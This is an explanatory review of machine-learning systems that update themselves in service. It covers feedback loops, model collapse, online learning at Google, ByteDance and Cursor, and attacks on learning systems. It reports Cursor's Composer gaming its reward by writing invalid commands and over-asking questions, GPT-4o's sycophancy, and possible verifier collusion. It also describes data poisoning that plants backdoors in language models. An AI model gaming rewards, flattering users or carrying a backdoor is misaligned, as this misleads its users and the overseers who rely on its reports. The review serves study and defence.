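Existing text can be used to check and reward a model's outputs automatically in subjects well beyond mathematics. He and colleagues describe methods that reward a model for predicting the next words of a document, and another that turns questions and answers from the web into multiple-choice tests in fields including law, physics and social science. But people still supply the answers, which are only as accurate and up to date as the web pages they come from.

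If the verifier is another model, it may share the first model's mistakes or learn to reward them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that this collusion can stay hidden while the reward keeps rising, and calls for evidence that remains independent of the training.

Verifiers can therefore replace most labelling where people can define success in advance and a program can check it, as in formal proofs, many calculations, games with fixed rules and well-tested software. They don't work for tasks whose answers depend on facts that no program can observe. A proof checker can't determine whether a patch on an X-ray is COVID-19 pneumonia or whether a warm motor is faulty. It also can't determine whether a chatbot should have refused a request, since that depends on what the user intends and what people are willing to allow.

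## Models and simulations of feedback loops

When no program can check a system's answers, people can often check them against natural labels, such as whether a loan was repaid or a patient survived. But the system's predictions may influence the outcomes that become its labels. Researchers can study such feedback loops with mathematical models and with simulations on old records, where they know what would have happened without the system.

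### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Suppose the percentage of borrowers who default averages 10 plus half the bank's last prediction. The first model predicts 0, and 10% default. After retraining, the model predicts 10, so the bank raises interest rates and 15% default. The next predictions are 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and they approach 20, where they stop changing because 10 + 20/2 = 20. If the factor were 1.2 instead of one half, the predictions would be 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and they would keep rising until nearly everyone defaulted.

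In general, let D(θ) be the distribution of the data that arise when people act on a model with parameters θ. Each round of retraining finds the best parameters for the data that the previous model brought about:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θₜ)

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable point, whatever the starting point, if

ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the data move for each unit of change in the parameters. The loss must curve upwards by at least γ everywhere, and β limits how fast its slope changes as the parameters or the data change. For the squared error of a single number, γ and β are both 2, so retraining settles if ε is below 1. This is why retraining reached a stable prediction with a factor of 0.5 but not with 1.2.

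If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. Neural networks usually don't meet the curvature condition, so *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the framework in terms of a model's predictions instead of its parameters.

### Why a stable point can be a bad one

The bank's final model accurately predicts that 20% of borrowers will default. But half of those defaults happen because of the interest rates the bank charges in response to the model. If the bank charged the rates that go with a predicted default rate of 0%, only 10% would default. Testing the model on recent borrowers would not reveal this, because they all paid the higher rates.

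A stable model may not be the most accurate one. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin and a feature X that is either +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θX, but the prediction also affects the coin, so the true probability is 0.5 + μX + εθX. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, retraining settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.267. When X is +1, the model then predicts heads with probability 76.7%, which matches the true probability.

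The average squared error is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.4. There, the model predicts a 90% probability of heads when X is +1, while the true probability is 80%. The model is overconfident, but it also makes the coin more predictable, so its average squared error is 0.170 instead of 0.179. Retraining would move the model away from this point, because it would correct the overconfidence.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable model and the most accurate one are close together when predictions only weakly influence the data. When the influence is stronger, they can be far apart. In an example from *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), retraining converges to the model with the highest loss.

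### Outcomes that nobody records

Predictions can also determine where anyone looks for outcomes. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model a police force with one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn contains red balls for incidents recorded in A and black balls for incidents recorded in B. Each day has two steps:

1. Draw a ball at random and put it back. The officer patrols A if the ball is red and B if it is black.
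2. If the officer finds a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

If both areas have the same crime rate, the proportion of red balls settles at a random value that depends on how many balls of each colour there were at the start, so the system never learns that the rates are equal. If the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, B has only 52% of the crime, but its share of patrols approaches 100% because more patrols produce more records, which lead to more patrols.

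Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with data from Oakland, California. They started with 609 and 379 balls for the two areas with the most recorded incidents. Based on separate estimates of drug use from public health data, 56.7% of patrols should have gone to the first area, but the simulation ended up sending all of them there.

Residents also report crimes in places where no officer is on patrol, which weakens the loop. If their reports count as much as officers' discoveries, the formula in the paper gives the first area a share of about 60%, which is much closer to the true share but still too high. This calculation assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence against that assumption.

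The proposed correction is to draw a second ball after each discovery and record the incident only if the two colours differ. Suppose that 90 of 100 patrols go to A and the other 10 go to B, and that each patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in either area. Officers will find about nine crimes in A and one in B. On average, the rule keeps a tenth of the incidents from A and nine tenths of those from B, which leaves 0.9 incidents for each area. Weighting each incident by the inverse of its area's chance of being patrolled has the same effect.

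With this correction, the simulated patrols matched the estimated crime rates. Ensign and colleagues also applied it to PredPol, a commercial policing program, by filtering the program's input data. In 300 simulated one-year runs, PredPol's predictions swung widely without the filter. With the filter, they were still noisy but stayed around the correct ratio. The correction requires some patrols in every area, because an area without patrols produces no discoveries to reweight.

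Ensign and colleagues point out that the same problem affects hiring, where employers see the performance only of people they hired, and predictions of reoffending, where the outcome is known only for prisoners who were released. Researchers call these outcomes selective labels, because they exist only for cases that the system or its users selected. Selective labels make some mistakes much harder to correct than others. If a bank wrongly approves a loan, it will see the default. But suppose its model predicts that 30% of a certain group would default, when the true figure is 5%, and the bank rejects them all. Retraining the model on new records won't correct the error, because none of them will show whether people in that group repay their loans.

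Doctors can face a similar loop without any software. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* describes how studies of diagnosed patients shape doctors' understanding of a disease, which then affects whom they diagnose.

### Hospital models that alter their own labels

A hospital may record every outcome and still have misleading labels, because its model changed some of the outcomes. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated cases in which a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors therefore give palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient dies as a result. The simulation used records of 31,269 intensive care stays, about 10% of which ended in death.

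The experimenters set the initial alarm threshold so that 20% of survivors would trigger a false alarm. In a group of 1,000 patients with 100 deaths, that means 180 false alarms among the 900 survivors. If doctors follow every alarm, the new records contain 280 deaths, and all the false alarms look like correct predictions. After retraining on these records, the model raises more false alarms.

Without this loop, a model updated every year performed much better than a fixed model trained on data from 1996 and 1997. With the loop, the fixed model performed better. A logistic regression model's false alarms kept increasing while its AUROC stayed roughly the same, so testing its ranking alone would have missed this problem.

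Refitting the model on only the latest year of data was among the worst ways to update it, although earlier research on the same hospital had favoured this method. False alarms rose more slowly when updates included the original training data or when doctors relied on the model only part of the time. Adam and colleagues describe their study as a worst-case analysis.

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated the opposite case, in which alarms save lives. If half of the patients with a certain pattern of test results would die without extra care, and acting on an alarm saves half of those, the hospital's records will show that only 25% of patients with this pattern die. A model retrained on these records predicts a lower risk, perhaps too low to trigger an alarm, so the next such patients may not get the extra care.

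Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme example of this kind of loop. If the outcome never happens after a warning and always happens without one, the model switches between warning and not warning each time it is retrained, and it is always wrong.

Vaid and colleagues ran simulations on about 130,000 intensive-care admissions from two hospital systems. In one, they divided the records into ten periods, trained a model to predict deaths, and simulated its use in the next period before retraining it. After each update they reset the alarm threshold so that the model would catch 90% of deaths. They then measured specificity, the proportion of survivors for whom the model raises no alarm. When just 5% of correct alarms prevented a death, one round of retraining left specificity at 0.27 (730 false alarms per 1,000 survivors), compared with 0.44 (560 false alarms) without any influence from the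 model.

In another simulation, a model for predicting kidney injury corrupted the training data for a new model for predicting death. Preventing a kidney injury can also prevent a death it would have caused. The training data contained 1,074 deaths, of which 404 were linked to a kidney injury. When half of the correct kidney alarms worked, 185 of these deaths changed to survivals. The new model's developers would have trained it on altered labels without having deployed any model themselves.

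| Specificity | No influence | 5% of correct alarms work | 50% of correct alarms work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained model of deaths, average over all rounds | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| New model of deaths, after use of the kidney model | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

Prevented deaths may not explain all of the decline in the first row. The simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients the model had correctly classed as safe, to represent neglect by staff who relied on that classification. If the model has to catch 90% of all deaths, deaths among patients who look healthy force the threshold down. The rate of neglect was the same however many alarms worked, and the baseline presumably included no neglect, which could be why most of the decline had already occurred when 5% of alarms worked.

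The published version of the study found a similar range of effects, with the model losing between 9% and 39% of its specificity after one round of retraining, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

The survivals in these simulated records are accurate, and anyone who checked the patient's chart would enter the same label. But the label doesn't show whether the patient would have survived without the alarm, and the model needs that information to predict who is in danger. An audit of recent cases would collect the same outcomes, already altered by the alarms. Labels alone therefore do not fix a feedback loop, because the loop may have produced them.

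### Training on earlier models' outputs

Generative models can form a feedback loop without affecting any outcome in the world, if their outputs end up in the training data of later models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) found that indiscriminate training on generated content causes "irreversible defects". Rare content disappears from the models' outputs, which become narrower.

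Sampling alone can cause such a loss. Suppose one in 1,000 texts mentions a rare disease, and a model reproduces this frequency perfectly. If it generates 1,000 texts to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. A successor trained only on those texts can't learn about it, and neither can any later model in the chain.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that this recursive degradation depends on replacing the old data. In their experiments, models did not collapse when generated data accumulated alongside the original data.

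The simplest possible model, an estimated average, shows why keeping the data matters. The first estimate comes from n real measurements with variance σ². Each model then generates n new values with the same variance around its own estimate. If the next model uses only these values, every generation adds a new sampling error, and the expected squared error after T generations is

T × σ²/n

If the new values join all the earlier ones, the batch added in generation T makes up only 1/T of the data. Its sampling error moves the estimate by only 1/T as much, so the expected squared error is

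(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/T²) × σ²/n

After 100 generations, the squared error is 100 times the original if each batch of data replaces the last, but 1.63 times the original if the batches accumulate. With accumulation, the error never exceeds 1.65 times the original, no matter how many generations follow.

Researchers now debate how much harm remains when developers keep real data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) lists proofs that mixing real and generated data reduces the problem for many kinds of model. But *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating large amounts of generated data still produces a worse final model than training on real data alone, as in the example of the average. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a theoretical result that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving further.

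These findings are compatible, because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues had already identified at least four phenomena in research on collapse, including unlimited growth in error and convergence on a few outputs. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), stability depends on the quality of the first model, the proportion of real data that developers keep, and how the amount of training data changes over time. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) reports that checking generated data before training can also help if the check is good enough.

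Keeping the original data only partly solves the problem for a self-updating system, which also needs new real data to follow drift. Developers then have to separate that new data from generated data. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that earlier studies of collapse offered no procedure for deciding whether an unlabelled collection of text is contaminated. Recording where each text came from when it is collected would make this easier.

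### Random choices, holdout groups and records

One remedy for selective labels is to make some decisions at random. The bank that rejects a whole group could approve 2% of that group's applicants by lottery. Out of 10,000 applicants, 200 would get loans. If ten defaulted, the bank would estimate a default rate of 5%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points, which is enough to show that the predicted 30% was wrong. When it retrains the model, it can count each of these loans 50 times to represent the applicants it rejected. However, the bank loses money on some loans it would otherwise have refused.

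Adam and colleagues doubt that hospitals would accept such randomisation. If two similar patients received different predictions by chance, clinicians might stop trusting the model.

A holdout group avoids inconsistent predictions. The model makes a prediction for everyone, but nobody sees or acts on the predictions for a randomly chosen group. Among the patients whose risk of death falls from 50% to 25% when staff respond to an alarm, those in the holdout group would still have a risk of 50%. Retraining on the holdout group would preserve the alarm, and comparing the group with the other patients would measure how many lives the alarm saves. But for every 100 of these patients in the holdout group, 25 would die whom the alarm could have saved. A hospital could hardly justify this once it knew that the alarm worked. A holdout group is easier to defend for decisions such as matching drivers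 to riders, where mistakes do much less harm.

Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals record when and how clinicians act on predictions. They concede that this may mean suspending models until hospitals have software that can keep these records. According to ACP Internist, most of the study's proposed remedies depend on this information.

With such records, engineers could leave affected patients out of the training data. In the simulation by Adam and colleagues, leaving out every patient whom the model had flagged worked almost as well as removing exactly the false labels. This worked less well in the simulations by Vaid and colleagues, where neither leaving out patients whose alarms staff had acted on nor marking them in the data fully restored performance. Because these patients are mostly the sickest, leaving them out makes the remaining data less representative and deaths even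 rarer in it.

Records show which patients the model affected, but not what would have happened to them otherwise. They are more useful when some decisions are random, because engineers then know how likely each decision was and can weight the outcomes accordingly.

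## Systems that learn in service, from ordinary and hostile users

Online services can often collect outcomes within minutes and tolerate frequent small mistakes, so some companies have let models learn from their users for more than a decade. These companies' reports are the closest thing to a record of how self-updating systems perform in use. How far that evidence applies elsewhere depends on what signal each system learns from, how soon the signal arrives, how much harm an error does, and who can undo a bad update.

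### Clicks as labels

*Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes the model Google used to estimate how likely a person was to click on a search ad. The estimate is one input to an auction, run at each search, that determines which ads appear, in what order, and what advertisers pay for a click. The model made billions of predictions a day and learned from clicks and non-clicks as they came in.

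The model is a logistic regression. It has a weight for each feature of the query and the ad, such as a particular word. It adds up the weights of the features that are present and converts the total into a probability p. Once it is known whether the person clicked (y = 1) or not (y = 0), the basic online method changes the weight of every feature that was present:

new weight = old weight + η × (y − p)

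where η sets the size of the step. Suppose p is 5% and η is 0.1. A click raises each of these weights by 0.095, and a non-click lowers it by 0.005. If five people in 100 click, the five increases and 95 decreases cancel out, so the estimate stays at about 5%. If ten in 100 click, the increases outweigh the decreases and the estimate rises. Entropy minimisation, which ignores the true answer, can't correct itself like this.

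Google's version also gives each feature its own step size, so the weight of a common word changes little with each new example while the weight of a rare one can still change quickly. This reduced 1 − AUROC, the model's shortfall from perfect ranking, by 11.2%. McMahan and colleagues consider a 1% reduction large in this setting.

Google also uses the same clicks to test the model. It records each prediction before the model learns from the outcome, so it can use every example first for testing and then for training. This gives an up-to-date measure of accuracy without holding any data back from training. Click rates vary with the time of day and the country, so the engineers compare each new version with a baseline on the same data. They also break the results down by country and topic, because a small average gain can hide a loss in one country or topic.

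Google's system receives an enormous number of labels, so its success doesn't show that a system can do without them. A click is also exactly what the model is supposed to predict. In slides about the system, McMahan and colleagues point out that the search engine earns money only if the user clicks, so an ad that nobody wants loses the company a little revenue and wastes some of the user's attention.

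Even with so many labels, the system has a selective labels problem, because it gets labels only for ads that the auction showed. McMahan and colleagues note that it must sometimes show ads it has little data about. They also correct predictions that are too high or too low on average, but warn that, because of the feedback loop, they can't give theoretical guarantees about the effect of this correction without strong additional assumptions.

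### How much fresh data is worth

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, built a recommendation system called Monolith that updates even its largest models within minutes. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) explain in *Monolith* that a user's interests can change from one minute to the next, which makes concept drift a constant problem. The system logs what it showed each user and what the user did, combines the two records into labelled examples, and trains on them immediately.

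About once a minute, Monolith copies the parameters that represent individual users and items to the machines that serve users, sending only those that have changed. The network shared by all users changes more slowly, and Monolith copies its parameters once a day. The fastest updates therefore mostly record what particular people like and which items are popular, while the general rules for combining this information stay the same between daily updates.

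To measure the value of fresh data, Liu and colleagues used a public collection of ad clicks covering seven days. They trained a model on the first five days and simulated its use over the last two, either leaving it unchanged or updating it at regular intervals. They scored each version on new data before training on that data:

| Interval between updates | AUROC with updates | AUROC without updates | Gain in percentage points |
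| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% | 0.24 |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% | 0.34 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% | 0.37 |

Updating every five hours gave about two thirds of the largest gain, and going from hourly to half-hourly updates added only 0.02 points. By Google's measure, the largest gain is a 1.8% reduction in 1 − AUROC, which would be valuable in a large advertising business. But the unchanged model was never more than two days old, so the experiment doesn't show how far it would eventually have fallen behind.

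ByteDance also compared the two approaches on live traffic for one of its advertising models. Over seven days, it reported daily AUROC improvements of 14% to 18% from online training. The paper does not explain how ByteDance calculated these percentages, which are so much larger than the gains in the table that they probably measure something different.

Some of Monolith's labels arrive late because a user may see a product today and buy it several days later. Suppose that 1,000 people see a product, 20 buy it the same day and another 30 buy it within a week. A model that counts everyone who hasn't bought by the end of the day as a refusal will learn a purchase rate of 2%, when the true rate is 5%. If it waits a week, it gets the right figure but can't react to anything that happened in the meantime. Monolith stores the details of each recommendation on disk so that it can match them with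 later actions, but it still has to wait for those actions to happen.

The system saves a copy of its training parameters every day, an interval Liu and colleagues chose with hardware failures in mind. They assume 1,000 machines, each with a 0.01% chance of failing on a given day, so one fails about every ten days. If the service has 15 million daily users, each failure erases one day of what the system learned about 15,000 of them, and the company found almost no effect on quality. The saved copies could also help engineers undo a harmful update, but only if someone noticed the harm and knew when it had begun.

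### Learning from programmers' reactions

Cursor, whose code editor includes the Tab model for suggesting edits, has published more recent accounts of learning from users. A programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key, so the signal usually arrives within moments. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If p is the chance that the programmer will accept, the average reward for a suggestion is

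0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model earns more by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward also takes into account the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The training method needs reactions to the version it is about to change. Reactions to an older version are less useful because the current one may make different suggestions. Cursor therefore releases new versions throughout the day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain note that most language model providers release one every few months.

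The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, but programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number accepted stayed about the same. If programmers had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79 and ignore 49 instead of 70. This would make it easier to concentrate, but it doesn't show that the model had become better at writing code. Cursor compared the new model only with the previous one, so the figures also don't separate the benefit of frequent updates from the benefit of the new reward.

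Composer, Cursor's model for longer programming tasks, can read files, run commands and change code. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, reported that Cursor could release an improved version as often as every five hours. Each cycle has four steps:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
2. It converts users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all of the model's weights.
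3. It runs the new version on a set of tests to look for significant losses in performance.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version.

The tests in step 3 are an update gate, because a new version must pass them before it replaces the current one. The post does not specify whether a person also approves each version, so it is unclear whether Composer updates itself in the strict sense.

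Cursor compared versions of Composer by giving them to different groups of users. Composer's changes remained in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and response times fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no margins of error for these figures. If the training reward used the same user reactions, the comparison partly measured the behaviour that the training was designed to produce.

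### Two ways that Composer gamed its reward

Jackson and colleagues also disclose two cases of reward hacking. Composer uses tools by writing commands in a fixed format, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid command. The model learned to write invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because discarded examples couldn't lower its reward.

Suppose a success earns 1, a failure loses 1, and the model has a 20% chance of solving a task. A real attempt then earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a broken command earns zero. Training therefore rewarded Composer for preventing outcomes from being recorded, whereas in the lending and policing examples, missing outcomes were a side effect of the system's decisions. Cursor removed this incentive by counting broken commands as failures.

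The other case was harder to notice. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty for risky code by asking a clarifying question instead of writing code. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged Composer from asking too many questions. The share of replies with edits would have fallen sharply if Cursor's engineers had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

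Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in this kind of training but also easier to detect, because real users notice when their work isn't getting done. They add that if the reward reflects what users want, a higher reward means a better model. In both of these cases the reward had not reflected what users wanted, and engineers had to find out why. Rewards from other sources can be hacked too. Cursor reports unexpected reward hacking in a later model, Composer 2.5, on artificial tasks that used program tests as the reward.

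User feedback may become slower as Composer takes on more work. Users currently respond within an hour of a suggested edit, but Cursor expects future agents to work in the background for several hours. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer, because users will be judging a finished result. But a programmer who accepts that result may not discover a security flaw in it until months later, if ever.

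### When users approve of the wrong behaviour

Users can also like a change that is bad for them. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

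OpenAI trained a new version of GPT-4o, tested it, and released it, as it had with earlier updates, so the model was not updating itself. The episode is still relevant because the training and the decision to release it both relied on users' approval, which a self-updating chatbot could easily use as its main signal.

The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. It also included changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

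For example, suppose the main reward is 0.8 for an honest reply and 0.6 for a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the gap by 0.08 in favour of the flattering reply. The honest reply still leads by 0.12 after one change and by 0.04 after two. After all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.04 and training starts to favour it, a problem that testing each change separately would not reveal.

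OpenAI's tests on prepared questions generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy. A small share of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the positive results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

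The trial could not have been an independent check, because it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as training did. If people tend to approve of flattery, their ratings will favour it in both. A larger trial would only have measured this preference more precisely. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first report on the episode, attributes the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. A person may rate a reply highly because it agrees with them, then regret acting on it long after the rating was recorded.

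By Sunday, two days after completing the release, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. To reduce the harm quickly, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. The company could do this because it had kept that version, which people knew and preferred.

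A model that changed every five hours could have gone through about 19 versions in the four days between the start of the release and the start of the rollback. Engineers would have had to work out which version was the last good one. If the behaviour had changed slightly with every update, there might have been no single version that looked bad enough to cause alarm. OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good.

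### What happened to Tay

The people in these examples were using the products normally, but a system that learns from the public also has to deal with people who want it to fail. The best-known example is Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) described it as an experiment in real-time machine learning. Within a day Tay was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

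In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft blamed Tay's failure on a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability. The company had built filters, studied how different groups of users responded, and tested Tay under various conditions, but overlooked this type of attack. It had also run XiaoIce, a chatbot in China with about 40 million users, and apparently expected that experience to carry over better than it did.

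Microsoft's chatbot Tay is less clear evidence that chatbots can learn bigotry from their users than people often suggest. Tay's website claimed that it became smarter the more people chatted with it, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016), a student newspaper, reported that users could also get Tay to post their own words by telling it to repeat after them. A chatbot that had the same command but did not learn from users would have posted the same messages. Microsoft did not disclose how much of the offensive output came from repetition and how much from learning.

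Tay is therefore weak evidence about the dangers of learning from users. It is better evidence that tests with cooperative people do not show how a system will behave when thousands of strangers try to break it. That applies to frozen systems too, but they return to their tested behaviour when the attackers leave, while a system that has learned from the attackers may not.

### Attacks on test-time adaptation

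An attacker can also interfere with image classifiers that adapt without labels. A frozen classifier judges each picture separately, so a hostile user's misleading picture affects only its own result. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) found in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* that when a model adapts to a batch of pictures from different users, malicious pictures could make it misclassify other people's unaltered ones.

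The weakness arises because many adapting classifiers recompute μ and σ, the mean and standard deviation of each feature, from all the pictures in the current batch. A few extreme values can shift an average. If 190 measurements average 0 and another ten average 20, the overall average is 1, although only 5% of the measurements are unusual. In tests by Wu and colleagues on ImageNet-C, when malicious pictures made up 5% of the batch, the classifier gave a chosen picture the attacker's chosen wrong label more than 92% of the time.

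Recomputing the mean and standard deviation for every batch kept errors from building up in the long experiments on artificially corrupted data. It does not protect against hostile users, because an attack can take effect within a single batch.

These results assume an attacker who knows the model's parameters and can see the other pictures in the batch, as a malicious employee might. Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that such assumptions may exaggerate the danger. They tested more realistic attacks, including some by attackers who can't see other users' pictures, and concluded that adapting models are more robust than researchers had believed. A company can make these conditions more likely by keeping its model private and preventing users from seeing each other's data, though it can't rule out an attack by an insider.

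Wu and colleagues also tested two defences. The first starts with a model trained to resist deliberately misleading pictures. The second combines the batch's μ and σ with the values from the original training data. If each has equal weight in the example above, and the training average was 0, the distorted average falls from 1 to 0.5. Using both defences together reduced the effect of the attacks, but the original values also limit how far the model can adjust to real fog. Methods that adapt to each picture separately, such as MEMO, avoid these attacks entirely, although Wu and colleagues note that these methods usually perform worse.

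### How little poisoned data can be enough

Data poisoning means placing harmful examples in the data a model will learn from. Some attackers use it to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

Researchers had often assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The documents were designed to create a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish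 after a trigger phrase.

The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked in models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data for the largest model. If the attack had required 0.1% of the data, as in an earlier experiment, it would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

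The number of poisoned examples was also the main factor when Souly and colleagues gave finished models further training. They poisoned data meant to teach models to refuse harmful requests, so that the models complied when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. Further training is closer to what happens in a self-updating system, which is already trained when it starts to learn from users. Souly and colleagues also cite earlier research that created a backdoor by poisoning human feedback, which is similar to the ratings people give a chatbot's replies.

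The experiments did not test a commercial model from pretraining to release. Souly and colleagues did not determine whether backdoors from pretraining would survive the later training that makes a model helpful and safe, and they describe earlier findings as inconclusive. Anthropic emphasises that the backdoors were simple and triggered low-stakes behaviour. More complex behaviour might require more poisoned examples. The figure of 250 is therefore not a general threshold and doesn't apply directly to systems that learn from clicks or accepted edits.

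The finding undermines the idea that data from many honest users will outweigh data from a few hostile ones. They often do outweigh ordinary errors. If one user in 1,000 clicks on ads at random, the effect on Google's estimates will be small. But a backdoor is triggered by inputs that honest users never produce, so their data contain almost nothing to contradict it.

Developers can defend against poisoning by filtering data before training and searching the model for hidden behaviour afterwards. Filtering alone may not be enough. Souly and colleagues cite a method for teaching a model a response that never appears in the training data. A service can also limit how much any one account contributes to an update and delay using new data until someone has had time to inspect it. These precautions slow down learning, and an attacker with many accounts can get around the limit.

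Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. In one experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German gradually became less effective over at least 1,700 further training steps. How quickly it faded depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed with the rest, but Souly and colleagues had too few cases to explain why. A self-updating system might benefit from this effect if the attack stopped. But to rely on it, developers would need data they knew to be clean, and they can't know that about new data from anonymous users.

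Restoring an earlier version is more reliable if the developers know when the attack began. This is hard to tell with a backdoor, which may have no visible effect until someone uses the trigger, perhaps months after the model learned it. By then, the developers may have deleted the last clean version, or restoring it may mean discarding months of useful learning.

### What companies leave out

Almost everything known about commercial systems that learn from users comes from their owners. A company has little reason to describe a system it quietly switched off, so published accounts probably overstate how often the approach succeeds. Cursor deserves credit for disclosing two cases of reward hacking, but it could disclose only the cases it had noticed. OpenAI and Microsoft explained their failures after users had seen them.

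Even then, the first explanation may leave out a lot. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, criticised OpenAI's first report on sycophancy as relatively thin and welcomed the second as much more thorough. In the second report, OpenAI disclosed that some testers had doubts before the release. Without that disclosure, outsiders could have concluded that nobody had seen warning signs.

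The successful systems also have unusually favourable conditions. Google, ByteDance and Cursor receive natural labels in large numbers, and a typical mistake wastes a few seconds of a user's time. None of their accounts describes a model that kept improving in service from unlabelled inputs alone. Their results are good evidence for updating frequently when outcomes arrive quickly and mistakes do little harm, but they provide little evidence about a medical model whose outcomes take years to appear, or one whose mistakes can kill.

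The difference in scale matters even where the labels are good. Suppose 80% of Composer's edits previously remained in users' code, and the reported improvement of 2.28% raised this to about 81.8%. Cursor would need roughly 7,500 edits from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. A popular code editor can collect those quickly, and Cursor can have its next version ready in five hours. A hospital with 1,000 patients a year would need about 15 years to detect an equally small improvement in a treatment's success rate.

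## Statistical tests for monitoring a changing model without labels

A hospital that needs years to collect enough outcomes still receives new inputs every day. Drift detectors compare these inputs with a reference sample and raise an alert when the two differ by more than a set amount. They take little compute and need no labels, but a change in the inputs does not always mean a loss of accuracy.

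### Why changes in the inputs are a poor alarm

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested several detectors on a simulated decline in which a classifier's precision, the share of its positive answers that were right, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. A detector that checked 22 input features raised occasional alerts, but it had also raised them before the decline, and they did not track the amount of drift. Tests on the three most influential features found no change, and a detector that examined the inputs together never raised an alert.

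With so many features, chance alone produces alerts. If 22 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one will give a false alarm in 68% of rounds. *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) describes the difficulty of telling noise from real change as the major drawback of detectors that work without labels.

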